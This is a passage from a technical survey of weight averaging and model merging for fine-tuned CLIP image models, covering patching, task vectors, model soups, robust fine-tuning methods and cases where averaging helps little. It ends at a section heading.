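As α increases, accuracy on the new task climbs steeply at first, while ImageNet accuracy barely moves until α is fairly large. Over a wide range in between, the model has learned most of the new task and forgotten little. An α of 0.5, the default for WiSE-FT, would have worked well here too. Across the nine tasks, it gave ViT-L/14 an average of 91.4% on the patching task, up from 60.5%, with ImageNet at 75.3%. The smaller ViT-B/32 went from 45.4% to 86.7% but lost 2.2 points on ImageNet.

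Patching sometimes reduced accuracy on other supported tasks by more than it did on ImageNet. At α = 0.5, the ViT-L/14 patched for traffic signs lost 0.2 points on ImageNet but 3.2 on CIFAR-10 and 5.1 on CIFAR-100. That was the largest CIFAR-100 loss among the nine patches, and patching on RESISC45 raised CIFAR-100 accuracy by 0.6 points. Ilharco and colleagues found that choosing α with a different supported task made little difference to the mean of patching and supported accuracy. But that mean can rise despite a 5-point loss on a supported task when accuracy on the patching task rises by nearly 50 points.

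### Larger models forget less

To compare models of different sizes, Ilharco and colleagues defined the accuracy distance to optimal. It is the gap between one patched model and an ideal pair of models, each with the α that suits its own task best:

½ × [max S(α) + max P(α)] − ½ × max [S(α) + P(α)],

where S(α) is accuracy on the supported task, P(α) is accuracy on the patching task, and each maximum is over all values of α. A distance of zero means that a single α is best for both.

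For ViT-B/32 and traffic signs, the best accuracies at any α were 63.4% on ImageNet and 98.6% on traffic signs, averaging 81.0%. The best single model, at α = 0.5, scored 60.0% and 96.8%, averaging 78.4%, which is 2.6 points lower. For ViT-L/14, the separate maxima were 75.6% and 99.3%. The model at α = 0.6 scored 75.1% and 98.9%, so its average was about half a point below that of the maxima.

The average distance over all the tasks also fell as models grew. One reason is that larger models forget less when fine-tuned. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, reports ImageNet accuracy after fine-tuning without averaging for eight of the nine tasks. On average, accuracy fell by 15.2 points for ViT-B/32, 10.0 for ViT-B/16 and 2.9 for ViT-L/14.

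The PAINT paper's explanation is that a larger network can fit new data with smaller changes. Consistent with this, the cosine similarity between the zero-shot and fine-tuned weights, which is 1 when they point in exactly the same direction, rose with model size. So did centred kernel alignment, which measures how similarly the two models represent the same pictures. These are correlations, since nobody varied the similarity while keeping the size fixed. Size was also not the only factor, since patching worked less well on CLIP's four ResNets, an older type of network, than on vision transformers of similar size. Larger ResNets again did better than smaller ones.

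### A tie with early stopping

On ImageNet and its shifts, WiSE-FT's curve was better than the results of early stopping or a penalty on distance from the zero-shot weights. In the patching experiments, averaging only matched these methods and changes to the learning rate. Some α could reach the same trade-offs between accuracy on the patching and supported tasks, though averaging again needed only one training run.

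Ilharco and colleagues also tried two established methods for reducing forgetting on three tasks. Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to the weights that matter most for the old data, so it needs some of that data. OpenAI has not released CLIP's training images, so the researchers used an open reproduction of CLIP. Elastic weight consolidation did slightly better than averaging on MNIST and EuroSAT and worse on SUN397. Learning without forgetting trains the model to keep its earlier outputs while it learns the new task. It at best matched averaging, and averaging the resulting weights with the original ones improved its performance.

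An alternative to patching is to add the new task's images to the original training data and retrain the model. This worked well in a small test with MNIST, but training a ViT-L/14 from scratch takes around 10,000 times as much computing as patching one.

### Improving on tasks the patch did not cover

A patched model can still classify images into any list of classes, so it can also be tested on tasks related to the one it was patched on. Ilharco and colleagues randomly split each dataset's classes into two halves, patched ViT-L/14 on one half and tested it on the other. Accuracy on the unseen half rose for all nine datasets, an effect they call broad transfer. The gains ranged from 0.8 points on RESISC45 to 19.4 points, and on EuroSAT accuracy rose from 79.9% to 87.2%.

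Transfer between different datasets was less reliable, though accuracy rose in seven of eight pairs. Patching on SVHN's house numbers raised accuracy on MNIST's handwritten digits by 16.8 points, and patching on one collection of traffic signs raised accuracy on another by 19.2 points. The exception was patching on EuroSAT, which lowered accuracy on RESISC45 from 71.0% to 69.7%, although patching on RESISC45 raised accuracy on EuroSAT by 10.2 points. The model may have learned less from EuroSAT because it has 10 classes and RESISC45 has 45, but the experiment does not establish this.

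Three further tests used known weaknesses of CLIP:

- **Misleading text.** CLIP may classify a cat as a dog if a note beside it has the word "dog" on it, an error known as a typographic attack. The researchers printed wrong class names on SUN397's pictures and patched on those. They then tested the model on 110 real photographs of objects with misleading notes, where it had to choose between the object and the word. ViT-L/14 improved by 41 points, though none of these objects was among SUN397's classes.
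- **Counting.** They patched on computer-generated images of 4, 5, 6, 8 or 9 objects and tested on images of 3, 7 or 10. Accuracy rose from 59% to over 99%.
- **Questions about pictures.** They turned each question and each of its 18 possible answers into a sentence, and CLIP picked the sentence that best matched the picture. Patching raised the accuracy of ViT-L/14 by 18 points.

ImageNet accuracy fell by less than one point in each of the three tests. The counting result is limited because the test pictures came from the same generator as the training pictures and the model chose among only three numbers. The test with misleading notes is harder because the model was patched using scenes with printed text, then tested on photographs of single objects with handwritten notes.

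### Patching on several tasks

Ilharco and colleagues compared three ways to patch one model on all nine tasks:

- Joint patching pools the training images of all the tasks, fine-tunes once and averages once.
- Sequential patching takes one task at a time. It fine-tunes, averages, and uses the averaged model as the starting point for the next task.
- Parallel patching fine-tunes nine copies of the original model, one per task, and then averages all of them with the original.

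Joint patching requires all the data at once. Sequential patching suits tasks that arrive over time, and parallel patching lets separate teams or machines do the training.

Each cell below gives average accuracy on the nine tasks, then ImageNet accuracy. The last row uses a separate model for each task, including the original model for ImageNet.

| Accuracy (%) | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|
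| Zero-shot | 45.4 / 63.4 | 60.5 / 75.5 |
| Parallel patching | 64.8 / 60.1 | 79.3 / 75.1 |
| Sequential patching, mean of three task orders | 76.2 / 55.4 | 87.4 / 73.3 |
| Joint patching | 86.8 / 61.5 | 92.5 / 75.2 |
| Separate specialists | 88.9 / 63.4 | 93.2 / 75.5 |

They summarise each model by its combined accuracy, the mean of the two numbers in a cell. Joint patching of ViT-L/14 produced a single model that came within 0.5 percentage points of the ten specialists. A jointly patched ViT-B/32 beat the zero-shot ViT-L/14 by 6.1 points while using about a twelfth of the computation per image.

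Fine-tuning ViT-B/32 on one task after another without averaging left its combined accuracy 4.6 points below the zero-shot model's. Sequential patching, which averages the weights after each task, left it about 11 points above. Forgetting still built up with patching. ViT-B/32 lost 8 points on ImageNet and ViT-L/14 lost about 2, and the gap to the specialist models widened as more tasks were added.

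Parallel patching had the lowest combined accuracy of the three, though it preserved ImageNet better than sequential patching did. Part of the problem is arithmetic. To avoid searching over nine coefficients, Ilharco and colleagues used a single α for the average of the nine fine-tuned models:

θ = (1 − α) × θ₀ + α × (θ₁ + … + θ₉) / 9.

Even at α = 1, no specialist has a share above one ninth, or about 0.11. A share of that size has little effect. In the first table, ViT-L/14 classified only 65.6% of the traffic signs correctly at α = 0.1.

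With two tasks, a full search over separate coefficients was feasible. For ViT-L/14 patched on MNIST and EuroSAT, this search raised average accuracy on the two tasks and ImageNet from 86.9% with equal shares to 90.9%. With all nine tasks, an automatic search for separate coefficients added only 0.3 to 0.4 points, so better coefficients may exist but are hard to find.

### From patches to task vectors

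*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* drops the requirement that each model's share lie between 0 and 1. It defines a task vector as the change that fine-tuning makes to the weights:

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ₀.

Adding λ × τ to the original weights, with λ between 0 and 1, is exactly PAINT with α = λ. But λ can also be negative, and several task vectors can go into one sum:

θ = θ₀ + λ × (τ₁ + … + τ_k).

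Parallel patching with nine tasks uses the same formula with λ = α/9. Here λ can be larger than one ninth, and Ilharco and colleagues chose it using validation data.

They tested addition with CLIP models fine-tuned on eight of the nine patching tasks, leaving out KITTI. Adding two task vectors gave a single model that kept, on average, 98.9% of the separately fine-tuned models' accuracy on the two tasks. Adding all eight kept 91.2%. The vectors for different tasks were nearly at right angles to each other, and the researchers suggest that this is why they interfere so little. The largest overlaps were between digit tasks and between the two satellite image tasks. Crisostomi (2026) later showed in the doctoral thesis *Model Merging* that, under standard assumptions, a task vector approximates a negative gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights reduces the training error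 fastest.

Subtracting a task vector makes a model worse at the task. For ViT-L/14, average accuracy on the subtracted task fell from 64.8% to 19.0%, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 75.5% to 72.9%. A random vector of similar size had much less effect on the task. Subtraction also worked on GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI language model. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned it on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting vector from the original model. The share of its outputs that a classifier marked as toxic fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, and it became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. Unlike averaging, subtraction moves the weights beyond the original model, away from the fine-tuned one.

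### Longer sequences and longer training

The percentages for addition cover only the added tasks. *SAFE-Merge* (Qiu, Liao and colleagues, 2026) measured how CLIP's other abilities change as the number of tasks grows. In its setting, separately fine-tuned models arrive one at a time and are merged without images from any task. Each cell gives average accuracy on the merged tasks, followed by average accuracy on three other datasets (ImageNet, ImageNet-R and ObjectNet), all for ViT-B/32.

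| Accuracy (%) | 8 tasks | 14 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 48.1 / 58.8 | 56.9 / 58.8 | 55.6 / 58.8 |
| Full task vectors added | 62.0 / 23.5 | 46.4 / 19.1 | 34.2 / 10.1 |
| Task arithmetic | 67.5 / 44.5 | 66.5 / 57.3 | 60.0 / 53.8 |
| SAFE-Merge | 83.0 / 56.7 | 79.2 / 56.4 | 73.5 / 54.9 |

Adding 20 task vectors at full strength made the model worse than the original, even on the tasks just added. Task arithmetic avoided this collapse, but with 8 tasks the model still lost 14 points on the outside datasets.

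SAFE-Merge selects which individual weight changes to keep. It estimates the risk of each change by weighing its overlap with the main directions of the original weight matrices, a stand-in for general knowledge, against its importance to the new task. It keeps the 30% to 50% of changes with the lowest risk and resets the others in the layers it edits. It then fits a small correction, only to the weights it kept, to recover some of the lost performance on the new task. With 20 tasks, it beat task arithmetic by 13.5 points on the merged tasks but by only about a point on the outside datasets. Its accuracy on the merged tasks still fell by almost 10 points as the number of tasks rose from 8 to 20.

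Other work also finds limits. *Task Addition and Weight Disentanglement in Closed-Vocabulary Models* (2025) tested image classifiers with ordinary classification layers and found that most performed well with two or three added tasks but got worse with more. *Lifelong Representations* (2026), a survey of continual learning in vision, describes a test in which merging successive CLIP models helped only a little compared with replay, which mixes old training data into the new. In another test it covers, merging through an exponential moving average gave the best balance between learning and forgetting.

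The results of patching also depend on how long the model is fine-tuned and how much of it is changed. In *On the Effectiveness of Adaptation Strategies for VLM-Based Federated Learning*, Lösche, Büyüktaş and colleagues (2026) applied PAINT to a ViT-L/14 that they had trained on satellite images from eight countries. The images for each country stayed separate, and a server repeatedly averaged the models trained on them. They trained for longer than Ilharco and colleagues had, and they changed both the image and text encoders. This training reduced ImageNet accuracy from 75.6% to 7.8% before any averaging with the original model. With averaging, even a low α reduced ImageNet accuracy by more than one point, and models from earlier in training gave a better compromise.

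Several things differed from the original experiments, but one comparison helps separate their effects. When they trained only the image encoder, ImageNet accuracy fell to 63.1% instead of 7.8%. Freezing the text encoder therefore seems to prevent most of the damage, and it also keeps the model able to handle new classes. LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains small matrices added to them, gave the best balance. It scored slightly higher than full fine-tuning on one of the two satellite measures and kept ImageNet accuracy at 75.1% without any averaging. *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise found that LoRA kept much more zero-shot accuracy than full fine-tuning at similar accuracy on the new task.

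## Later comparisons and settings where the gain shrinks

Like LoRA in the satellite experiments, several other training methods are meant to preserve more of the zero-shot model's robustness during fine-tuning. The best of them match or beat plain fine-tuning followed by averaging. Averaging the weights they produce with the zero-shot weights usually still helps, but the gain shrinks as the training method improves. On some datasets and networks, averaging makes performance worse.

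### Training the classifier first

LP-FT (linear probing then fine-tuning) first fits a new classification layer while the image encoder stays fixed, then trains the whole network from there. Kumar and colleagues proposed it in 2022 and explained why ordinary fine-tuning hurts robustness, an effect they call feature distortion. A new classification layer normally starts from random values, so its early errors are large, and training changes the encoder to reduce them. Those changes mostly affect the encoder's output for images like the training images. The classifier adapts to the changed outputs, but the encoder's output for very different images stays roughly the same, so the classifier no longer suits those images.

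A tiny network shows the effect. Its output is v × (b₁x₁ + b₂x₂), where b₁ and b₂ represent the encoder and v represents the classifier. Pre-training has left b₁ = b₂ = 1, and the right answer is always 2 × (x₁ + x₂), so v = 2 would solve the task for every input. Suppose every training example has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. Starting from v = 0, gradient descent in small steps changes v and b₁ together and stops near v = 1.25 and b₁ = 1.6, whose product is 2. Because x₂ is always 0 in training, b₂ stays at 1, and the network outputs about 1.25 instead of 2 on a shifted input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1. Fitting v alone first gives v = 2. This leaves no training error, so further training doesn't change b₁, and the network gets both inputs right.

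The argument fits CLIP less well. In the WiSE-FT experiments, fine-tuning started from the classifier built from text, which is far better than a random one, but accuracy on the distribution shifts fell. LP-FT still helps CLIP considerably on ImageNet, as the comparison below shows.

### Keeping CLIP's training objective

Goyal and colleagues introduced FLYP ("finetune like you pretrain") in 2022. It turns each label into a sentence such as "a photo of a dog" and trains both of CLIP's encoders to match pictures with sentences, as in pre-training. The fine-tuned text encoder then supplies the classifier, so FLYP adds no new classification layer.

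*Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Suzuki, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2025) introduces DiVE, which adds a constraint to FLYP. For each picture or caption, DiVE subtracts the vector CLIP gave it before fine-tuning from its current vector. If this difference is the same for every input, the distances between vectors are unchanged. DiVE therefore penalises variation in the differences on CC3M, a collection of three million captioned pictures. It pulls every difference towards a running average, and each picture's difference towards that of its caption. The correlation between pairwise distances before and after fine-tuning was 0.83 with FLYP and 0.98 with DiVE.

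The table gives results for ViT-B/16 after fine-tuning on ImageNet. The ten other tasks include flowers, pets, aircraft, textures and satellite images.

| Accuracy (%) | ImageNet | Average of the five shifts | Average of ten other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 68.3 | 58.7 | 66.0 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 81.3 | 54.9 | 35.7 |
| LP-FT | 81.7 | 60.3 | 51.0 |
| FLYP | 82.2 | 59.5 | 49.5 |
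| FLYP, then averaging | 82.5 | 62.3 | 57.3 |
| DiVE | 82.5 | 63.2 | 63.7 |
| DiVE, then averaging | 82.6 | 63.5 | 64.6 |

Plain fine-tuning reduced accuracy far more on the other tasks than on the shifts. Accuracy on flowers, for example, fell from 71% to 16%. LP-FT recovered about half of the lost accuracy on the other tasks and more than was lost on the shifts. It did not help on new camera locations in iWildCam, where it scored 34.7 and plain fine-tuning scored 35.0.

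Averaging improves FLYP by 2.8 points on the distribution shifts and 7.8 on the other tasks, but it improves DiVE by only 0.3 and 0.9 points. Without averaging, DiVE matches the averaged FLYP model's ImageNet accuracy and beats it by 0.9 points on the shifts and 6.4 on the other tasks.

The way Suzuki and colleagues chose α probably widens that gap. They tried nine values from 0.1 to 0.9 and took the one with the best ImageNet accuracy, apparently measured on the same images they used for their reported score. The best α for ImageNet tends to be too high for the distribution shifts, and they didn't consider accuracy on flowers or aircraft when choosing it. PAINT, by contrast, chooses α partly by accuracy on a supported task. A lower α would probably have reduced ImageNet accuracy a little and recovered more accuracy elsewhere.

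DiVE also needs resources that averaging does not. It used 2.7 times as much memory as FLYP and took 1.6 times as long to train, and its results depend on the extra captioned pictures. With 118,000 pictures instead of three million, it was level with averaged FLYP on the shifts, at 62.3%, and still 4.9 points ahead on the other tasks, at 62.2%. With 8,000, it scored 60.6% on the shifts and 55.2% on the other tasks, both below averaged FLYP.

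### More elaborate ways to combine two models

Other methods also start from an already fine-tuned model, as WiSE-FT does. Variance-reduction ensembling, from Zhu, Cui and Zhang, averages the predictions of the zero-shot and fine-tuned models in proportions that vary by image. It first collects the training images that the zero-shot model gets wrong and the fine-tuned model gets right. The closer a new image is to this collection, the more the fine-tuned model's prediction counts. Because the method combines predictions, it has to run both models.

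TIES and DARE discard some of the changes made by fine-tuning before merging the weights. TIES keeps only the largest changes and, when a change has different signs in different models, uses the dominant sign. DARE drops changes at random and scales up the rest to compensate. Both were designed to merge models trained for different tasks.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MERGETUNE*, train the model further instead. Starting from a blend of the zero-shot weights θ₀ and the fine-tuned weights θ₁, they look for new weights θ that minimise

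L(θ) + λ × ‖θ − θ₀‖² + β × (average of L at points between θ₁ and θ),

where L is the error on the fine-tuning data. The last term keeps the error low along the line between the fine-tuned model and the new one. Ideally, a matching term would keep CLIP's pre-training error low between θ₀ and θ, but that would require CLIP's training data. A second-order approximation, with the assumptions that θ₀ is near a minimum and that the error rises equally fast in every direction, reduces it to the squared distance in the middle term. This is the same penalty that could not match WiSE-FT's curve when Wortsman and colleagues used it alone.

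Wang and colleagues compared all these methods after fine-tuning the whole network on ImageNet. Each cell gives accuracy on ImageNet, then average accuracy across the five shifts.

| Accuracy (%) | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 81.3 / 53.7 | 76.2 / 44.2 |
| Weight averaging | 82.5 / 60.6 | 77.6 / 50.4 |
| Variance-reduction ensembling | 82.3 / 61.7 | 77.6 / 52.0 |
| TIES | 82.3 / 60.3 | 77.2 / 50.8 |
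| DARE | 81.1 / 53.4 | 77.4 / 51.3 |
| MERGETUNE | 82.3 / 62.3 | 77.8 / 52.7 |
| MERGETUNE, then averaging | 82.2 / 62.9 | 77.3 / 52.8 |

DARE was unstable, raising accuracy on the distribution shifts by 7.0 points for ViT-B/32 but lowering it by 0.3 points for ViT-B/16. TIES stayed close to plain averaging on both models, slightly worse on one and slightly better on the other.

TIES and DARE both produced merged models that were worse than either original in a test with little data, where the models trained on 16 images per class for half of each dataset's classes. The score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on the trained and untrained classes, averaged over 11 datasets. Zero-shot CLIP and CoOp, which learns vectors in place of words, both scored 71.7. Merging them scored 66.3 with TIES and 70.6 with DARE. The comparison does not include plain averaging, so we can't tell from it whether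 that would have failed too.

MERGETUNE raised CoOp's score to 77.2. But KgCoOp, an existing method that in this setting amounts to MERGETUNE without its last term, scored 77.0. Most of the improvement over CoOp therefore seems to come from the distance penalty.

MERGETUNE's lead over plain averaging on the ImageNet shifts depends on which averaged model it is compared with. The averaged ViT-B/16 in this comparison scored 60.6% on the shifts and 82.5% on ImageNet, while Wortsman and colleagues' even average of the same type of model scored 63.0% and 81.7%. A higher α in the first model would produce this pattern, though differences in fine-tuning may also contribute. MERGETUNE scored 62.3% on the shifts, between the two averages, and required a second training run as long as the first.

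Across the two comparisons, averaging added 6.9 points on the shifts to plain fine-tuning, 2.8 to FLYP, 0.6 to MERGETUNE and 0.3 to DiVE.

### Model soups, and a soup from one model

People who fine-tune a model usually try many training settings, keep the best model and discard the rest. A model soup instead averages the weights of these fine-tuned models. Wortsman and colleagues introduced this method in a separate 2022 paper. A uniform soup includes every model, while a greedy soup adds a model only if doing so improves the soup's accuracy on held-out images.

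The main drawback is the cost of training so many models. Abdollahpoorrostam, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2026), in *Model soups need only one ingredient*, propose MonoSoup, which edits a single fine-tuned model and uses no data. For each layer, it takes the change that fine-tuning made to the weight matrix and applies singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix into independent directions ordered by strength. It then separates the strong directions from the weak ones, multiplies the weak part of the change by

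w = ρ + (1 − ρ) × c,

and multiplies the strong part by 1 − w. Here c is the size of the weak part relative to the whole change, and ρ is the squared ratio of the strongest weak direction to the strongest direction overall. If c is 0.5 and ρ is 0.1, the weak part keeps 55% of its size and the strong part 45%. Since both multipliers always lie between 0 and 1, MonoSoup is in effect weight interpolation with two values of α per layer, which it computes from the weights themselves.

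The table shows results with 70 ViT-B/32 models that Wortsman and colleagues had fine-tuned and released.

| Accuracy (%) | ImageNet | Average of the five shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform soup of 70 models | 79.9 | 51.4 |
| Greedy soup from 70 models | 81.0 | 50.7 |
| Model with the best ImageNet score | 80.4 | 48.0 |
| The same after MonoSoup | 80.3 | 48.9 |
| Model with the best score on the shifts | 78.1 | 50.7 |
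| The same after MonoSoup | 78.2 | 50.9 |
| Model with the worst score on the shifts | 76.5 | 36.7 |
| The same after MonoSoup | 78.0 | 42.8 |

MonoSoup helps weak models most. The paper's title is a slight overstatement, since the uniform soup beat the best edited model here on the shifts and was 1.7 points ahead of it on ImageNet. Choosing the model that scores best on the shifts also requires labelled shifted images. A second version of MonoSoup, with a fixed threshold between strong and weak directions, raised that model to 51.6% on the shifts, just above the uniform soup, but the model still trailed the soup on ImageNet.

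Ordinary averaging remains useful after MonoSoup. On average over the 70 models, interpolating from the edited model gave a better curve than interpolating from the unedited one. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues also fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on mathematics and science questions. Applying MonoSoup to it raised scores by about one point on most of their tests.

A single WiSE-FT model can also compete with a soup on shifted images. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (Xiao, Tang and colleagues, 2023) reports 52.4% accuracy on these images for WiSE-FT with ViT-B/32 and α = 0.5, and 51.6% for the uniform soup. The soup was 3.4 points better on ImageNet, partly because its models were trained with more varied settings.

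### A zero-shot model that can only guess

WiSE-FT improved results on iWildCam and FMoW even though zero-shot CLIP was weak on both. In *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues (2023) found that this improvement did not extend to Camelyon, a dataset of small microscope images of tissue. The model has to decide whether each image contains tumour, and the shifted images come from a different hospital. Zero-shot CLIP classified about half of the shifted images correctly, which is about what guessing would achieve.

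These are the results for CLIP ViT-B/16 at three values of α. Each cell gives accuracy on images from the training hospitals, then on images from the new hospital.

| Accuracy (%) | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 302,436 training images | 50.5 / 51.6 | 75.7 / 70.6 | 99.5 / 94.3 |
| Average of three small subsets | 50.5 / 51.6 | 61.3 / 60.0 | 91.2 / 87.7 |

The even average lost 24 points at the new hospital with the full training set and 28 with the small subsets. Choosing between the two original models by coin flip for each image would have done better, at 72.9% and 69.6%. Singh and colleagues tried only these three values, so a value such as 0.9 might still help a little.

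Singh and colleagues' main finding was that only WiSE-FT with CLIP significantly improved robustness on all three of ImageNet, iWildCam and Camelyon. For Camelyon, they chose α by accuracy on validation images from the training hospitals, without using the shifted data. This gave α = 1, so the model they list as WiSE-FT is the fine-tuned model with no averaging. Its good result on Camelyon is evidence for fine-tuning CLIP from its text-based classifier.

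On iWildCam, which has 182 species, zero-shot CLIP averaged only 16.8% accuracy per species at new locations, though that is about thirty times better than chance. The equal-weight average still scored 44.9% with all the training images, compared with 33.9% for LP-FT from the same CLIP model. With a tenth of the images, the scores were 31.6% and 23.9%. The gain seems to depend on whether the zero-shot model has learned something relevant to the task, and comparing its score with chance is a quick way to check.

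Fine-tuning adds little when there are few labelled images. Zero-shot CLIP averaged 57.4% on the five ImageNet shifts. Fine-tuning on one image per class and averaging at α = 0.5 raised this by only 0.5 points. The gain was 0.8 points with five images per class, 1.0 with about thirteen, and 5.6 with the full training set. Averaging still did much better than LP-FT alone, which scored 23.2% on the shifts with one image per class.

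### Networks without a zero-shot classifier

Singh and colleagues tested MSN and DINO, two vision networks that had learned from ImageNet's images alone, without labels. Neither has a zero-shot version to average with, so they used the original encoder with a newly fitted classifier instead, which is the halfway stage of LP-FT. They averaged this model equally with the finished LP-FT model.

The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy on shifted images compared with LP-FT alone. It also shows whether averaging adds anything to LP-FT for these networks.

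| Change from averaging | Smallest subset | Middle subset | Largest subset | All training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, MSN | +2.2 | +2.9 | +2.7 | −0.3 |
| ImageNet, DINO | +0.1 | +1.0 | +1.2 | −18.6 |
| iWildCam, MSN | −0.3 | +1.3 | −2.6 | −5.7 |
| iWildCam, DINO | −1.7 | −0.7 | −0.9 | −4.7 |
| Camelyon, MSN | 0.0 | +0.4 | +0.9 | +5.2 |
| Camelyon, DINO | +0.3 | +2.1 | +0.3 | +1.6 |

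Averaging helped on the ImageNet shifts when labelled images were scarce, but hurt in seven of eight cases on iWildCam. On Camelyon, where it had failed badly for CLIP, it helped slightly in most cases. The difference is that the earlier model here already had a classifier fitted to the task.

The loss of 18.6 points for DINO is the most striking entry. The effective robustness that Singh and colleagues report implies that the averaged model scored about 56% on ImageNet itself, compared with about 81% for LP-FT. Accuracy therefore cannot have stayed high along the line between the two sets of weights that were averaged. The averaged model still had higher effective robustness than LP-FT, 9.2 points against 6.8, so that measure alone would be misleading here.

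### A fine-tuned model that averaging barely improves

Even with CLIP and ImageNet, α = 0.5 can be a poor choice. Xiao and colleagues wanted to stop fine-tuned models from relying on backgrounds, such as the flowers that butterflies often sit on. During fine-tuning, they replaced the parts of a picture that matter most for its label, usually the object, with pieces of another picture. They trained the model to match the original CLIP's features on these altered pictures while learning the correct labels for unaltered ones.

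Without averaging, their ViT-B/32 reached 77.5% on ImageNet and 53.1% on the shifts, compared with 76.6% and 52.4% for WiSE-FT. Their ViT-B/16 beat WiSE-FT by 0.7 points on ImageNet and 0.3 on the shifts.

They then averaged their own model's weights with zero-shot CLIP's, expecting a further gain. Accuracy on the shifts rose only for α close to 1, and accuracy on ImageNet fell even there. Xiao and colleagues suggest that their training moves the weights out of the region where plain fine-tuning and the zero-shot model both lie. Another possible explanation is that averaging with CLIP helps less when a model already outperforms it on the shifts. After plain fine-tuning, ViT-B/32 is 4.5 points worse than zero-shot CLIP on the shifts, so moving back towards CLIP recovers some accuracy. Their model is already 4.4 points better than CLIP, so there may be less to gain. The experiment does not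 separate the two explanations.

The averaged model was still useful as a teacher. When Xiao and colleagues also trained their model to imitate a WiSE-FT model's predictions, its accuracy improved slightly on both ImageNet and the shifted test sets.

### Images altered to fool the model

The robustness gains so far are for natural changes in images and do not extend to adversarial images, in which an attacker computes tiny pixel changes that make the model fail. In *The Geometry of Robustness*, Chopra, Halbe and colleagues (2026) attacked a WiSE-FT version of ViT-B/32 by changing each pixel by at most 4/255 of the brightness range, and its accuracy fell to 0%. Their method, which trains against such attacks, reached 22.4%.

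### Test-like pictures in CLIP's training data

A more basic objection is that ImageNet-R and ImageNet Sketch contain pictures from the internet, as does CLIP's training data. CLIP may do well on sketches because its training data included many of them. If so, the "shifted" images are only shifted for models trained on ImageNet alone.

Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *Domain Generalization In-the-Wild*, citing a retraining experiment by Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2024). Mayilvahanan's group filtered a public collection of web images by style to train CLIP models on natural photographs, without drawings or other renditions. The retrained models did considerably worse on the styles missing from their training data.

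In the first of two additional tests, Son and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on 33 other datasets. They scored each dataset by how far its images and class names were from ImageNet's. The fine-tuned model tended to do worse on more distant datasets (correlation −0.76).

In the second, they tried to make CLIP forget the styles in DomainNet, which includes clip art, paintings and sketches. They trained the image encoder until a small classifier could not tell DomainNet's pictures from random noise, while also training on captioned pictures to preserve its general abilities. Accuracy on DomainNet's sketches fell from 57.9% to 45.5%, while a control model without the forgetting step scored 57.2%. Existing robust fine-tuning methods did much worse when they started from this model. But CLIP also lost knowledge beyond these styles, as its average accuracy on the 33 other datasets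 fell from 51.1% to 45.5%, compared with 49.7% for the control.

If the objection is right, interpolation should help less on image styles or camera types that pre-training never covered, because averaging with the zero-shot model can restore what pre-training taught. Camelyon looks like an extreme case. Good results on ImageNet Sketch would then be weak evidence that interpolation helps on images from, say, a new medical scanner.

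The objection does not undermine the comparisons between models, because the zero-shot, fine-tuned and averaged models all share the same pre-training. Similar sketches in the pre-training data may explain why zero-shot CLIP does well on ImageNet Sketch, but they cannot alone explain why the averaged model does even better. For someone whose pictures resemble those on the web, it makes little practical difference whether the recovered accuracy comes from broad pre-training data or from a deeper ability to generalise.

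The best reply to the objection comes from an earlier experiment by Mayilvahanan's group, which removed the training images most similar to the test images until the rest were no closer to the test sets than ImageNet's own training images are. The retrained CLIP lost accuracy on some test sets but did well overall, so near copies of the test images are not enough to explain its robustness. The two experiments are compatible if CLIP needs some training images in the same style as a test image, but not close copies of it. Averaging also helped on FMoW and iWildCam, where zero-shot CLIP was weak, which is further evidence that memorised test images are not the whole explanation.

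## Why an averaged model can be more accurate than both originals

Averaged CLIP models were more accurate than both originals on ImageNet and most of its distribution shifts. Sometimes, though, averaging two models' weights gives accuracy between the two. *Winning the Leaderboard, Losing the Distribution* (2026) describes a speech recognition experiment in which averaging a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning gave a word error rate of 8.71% on one test, between the originals' 7.95% and 9.18%. Researchers have offered several explanations for the improvement, each with its own simplifying assumptions. The easiest case to analyse is fine-tuning that changes only the classification layer.

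### Two classifiers on one encoder

If the encoder g stays fixed, the averaged model's class scores for a picture x are

g(x)ᵀ[(1 − α) × W₀ + α × W₁] = (1 − α) × g(x)ᵀW₀ + α × g(x)ᵀW₁.

The right-hand side is an output ensemble with the same α. Averaging the weights therefore gives the same result for every image as averaging the outputs, as long as the ensemble averages the raw scores and not the probabilities computed from them. The remaining question is why an ensemble of two classifiers can be more accurate than either one alone.

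An averaged model can be more accurate than both originals only if the originals make different mistakes. Wortsman and colleagues measured this by counting the pictures on which the zero-shot and fine-tuned classifiers disagree and one of them is right. As a baseline, they used pairs of classifiers trained on different halves of ImageNet, because two classifiers trained on the same pictures end up nearly identical. The zero-shot and fine-tuned classifiers made clearly different predictions on both ImageNet and the distribution shifts, although they share an encoder.

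To benefit from the models' different mistakes, the ensemble has to match the correct model when they disagree. Suppose the zero-shot model gives a drawing 5 points for "lemon" and 2 for "tennis ball", and the fine-tuned model gives it 3 and 4. The averages are 4 and 3, so the ensemble predicts "lemon". When only two classes compete, an equal average always favours the model with the larger margin, which is the gap between its top two scores.

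Wortsman and colleagues found that the better model tends to have the larger margin. The fine-tuned classifier had the larger average margin on ImageNet, and the zero-shot classifier did under distribution shift. When the two disagreed in the ensemble at α = 0.5, the fine-tuned classifier prevailed more often on ImageNet and its near copy ImageNet-V2, and the zero-shot classifier prevailed more often on the other shifts. The ensemble therefore tends to follow the better model for each kind of picture, without any information about the picture's source.

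### The line between two whole networks

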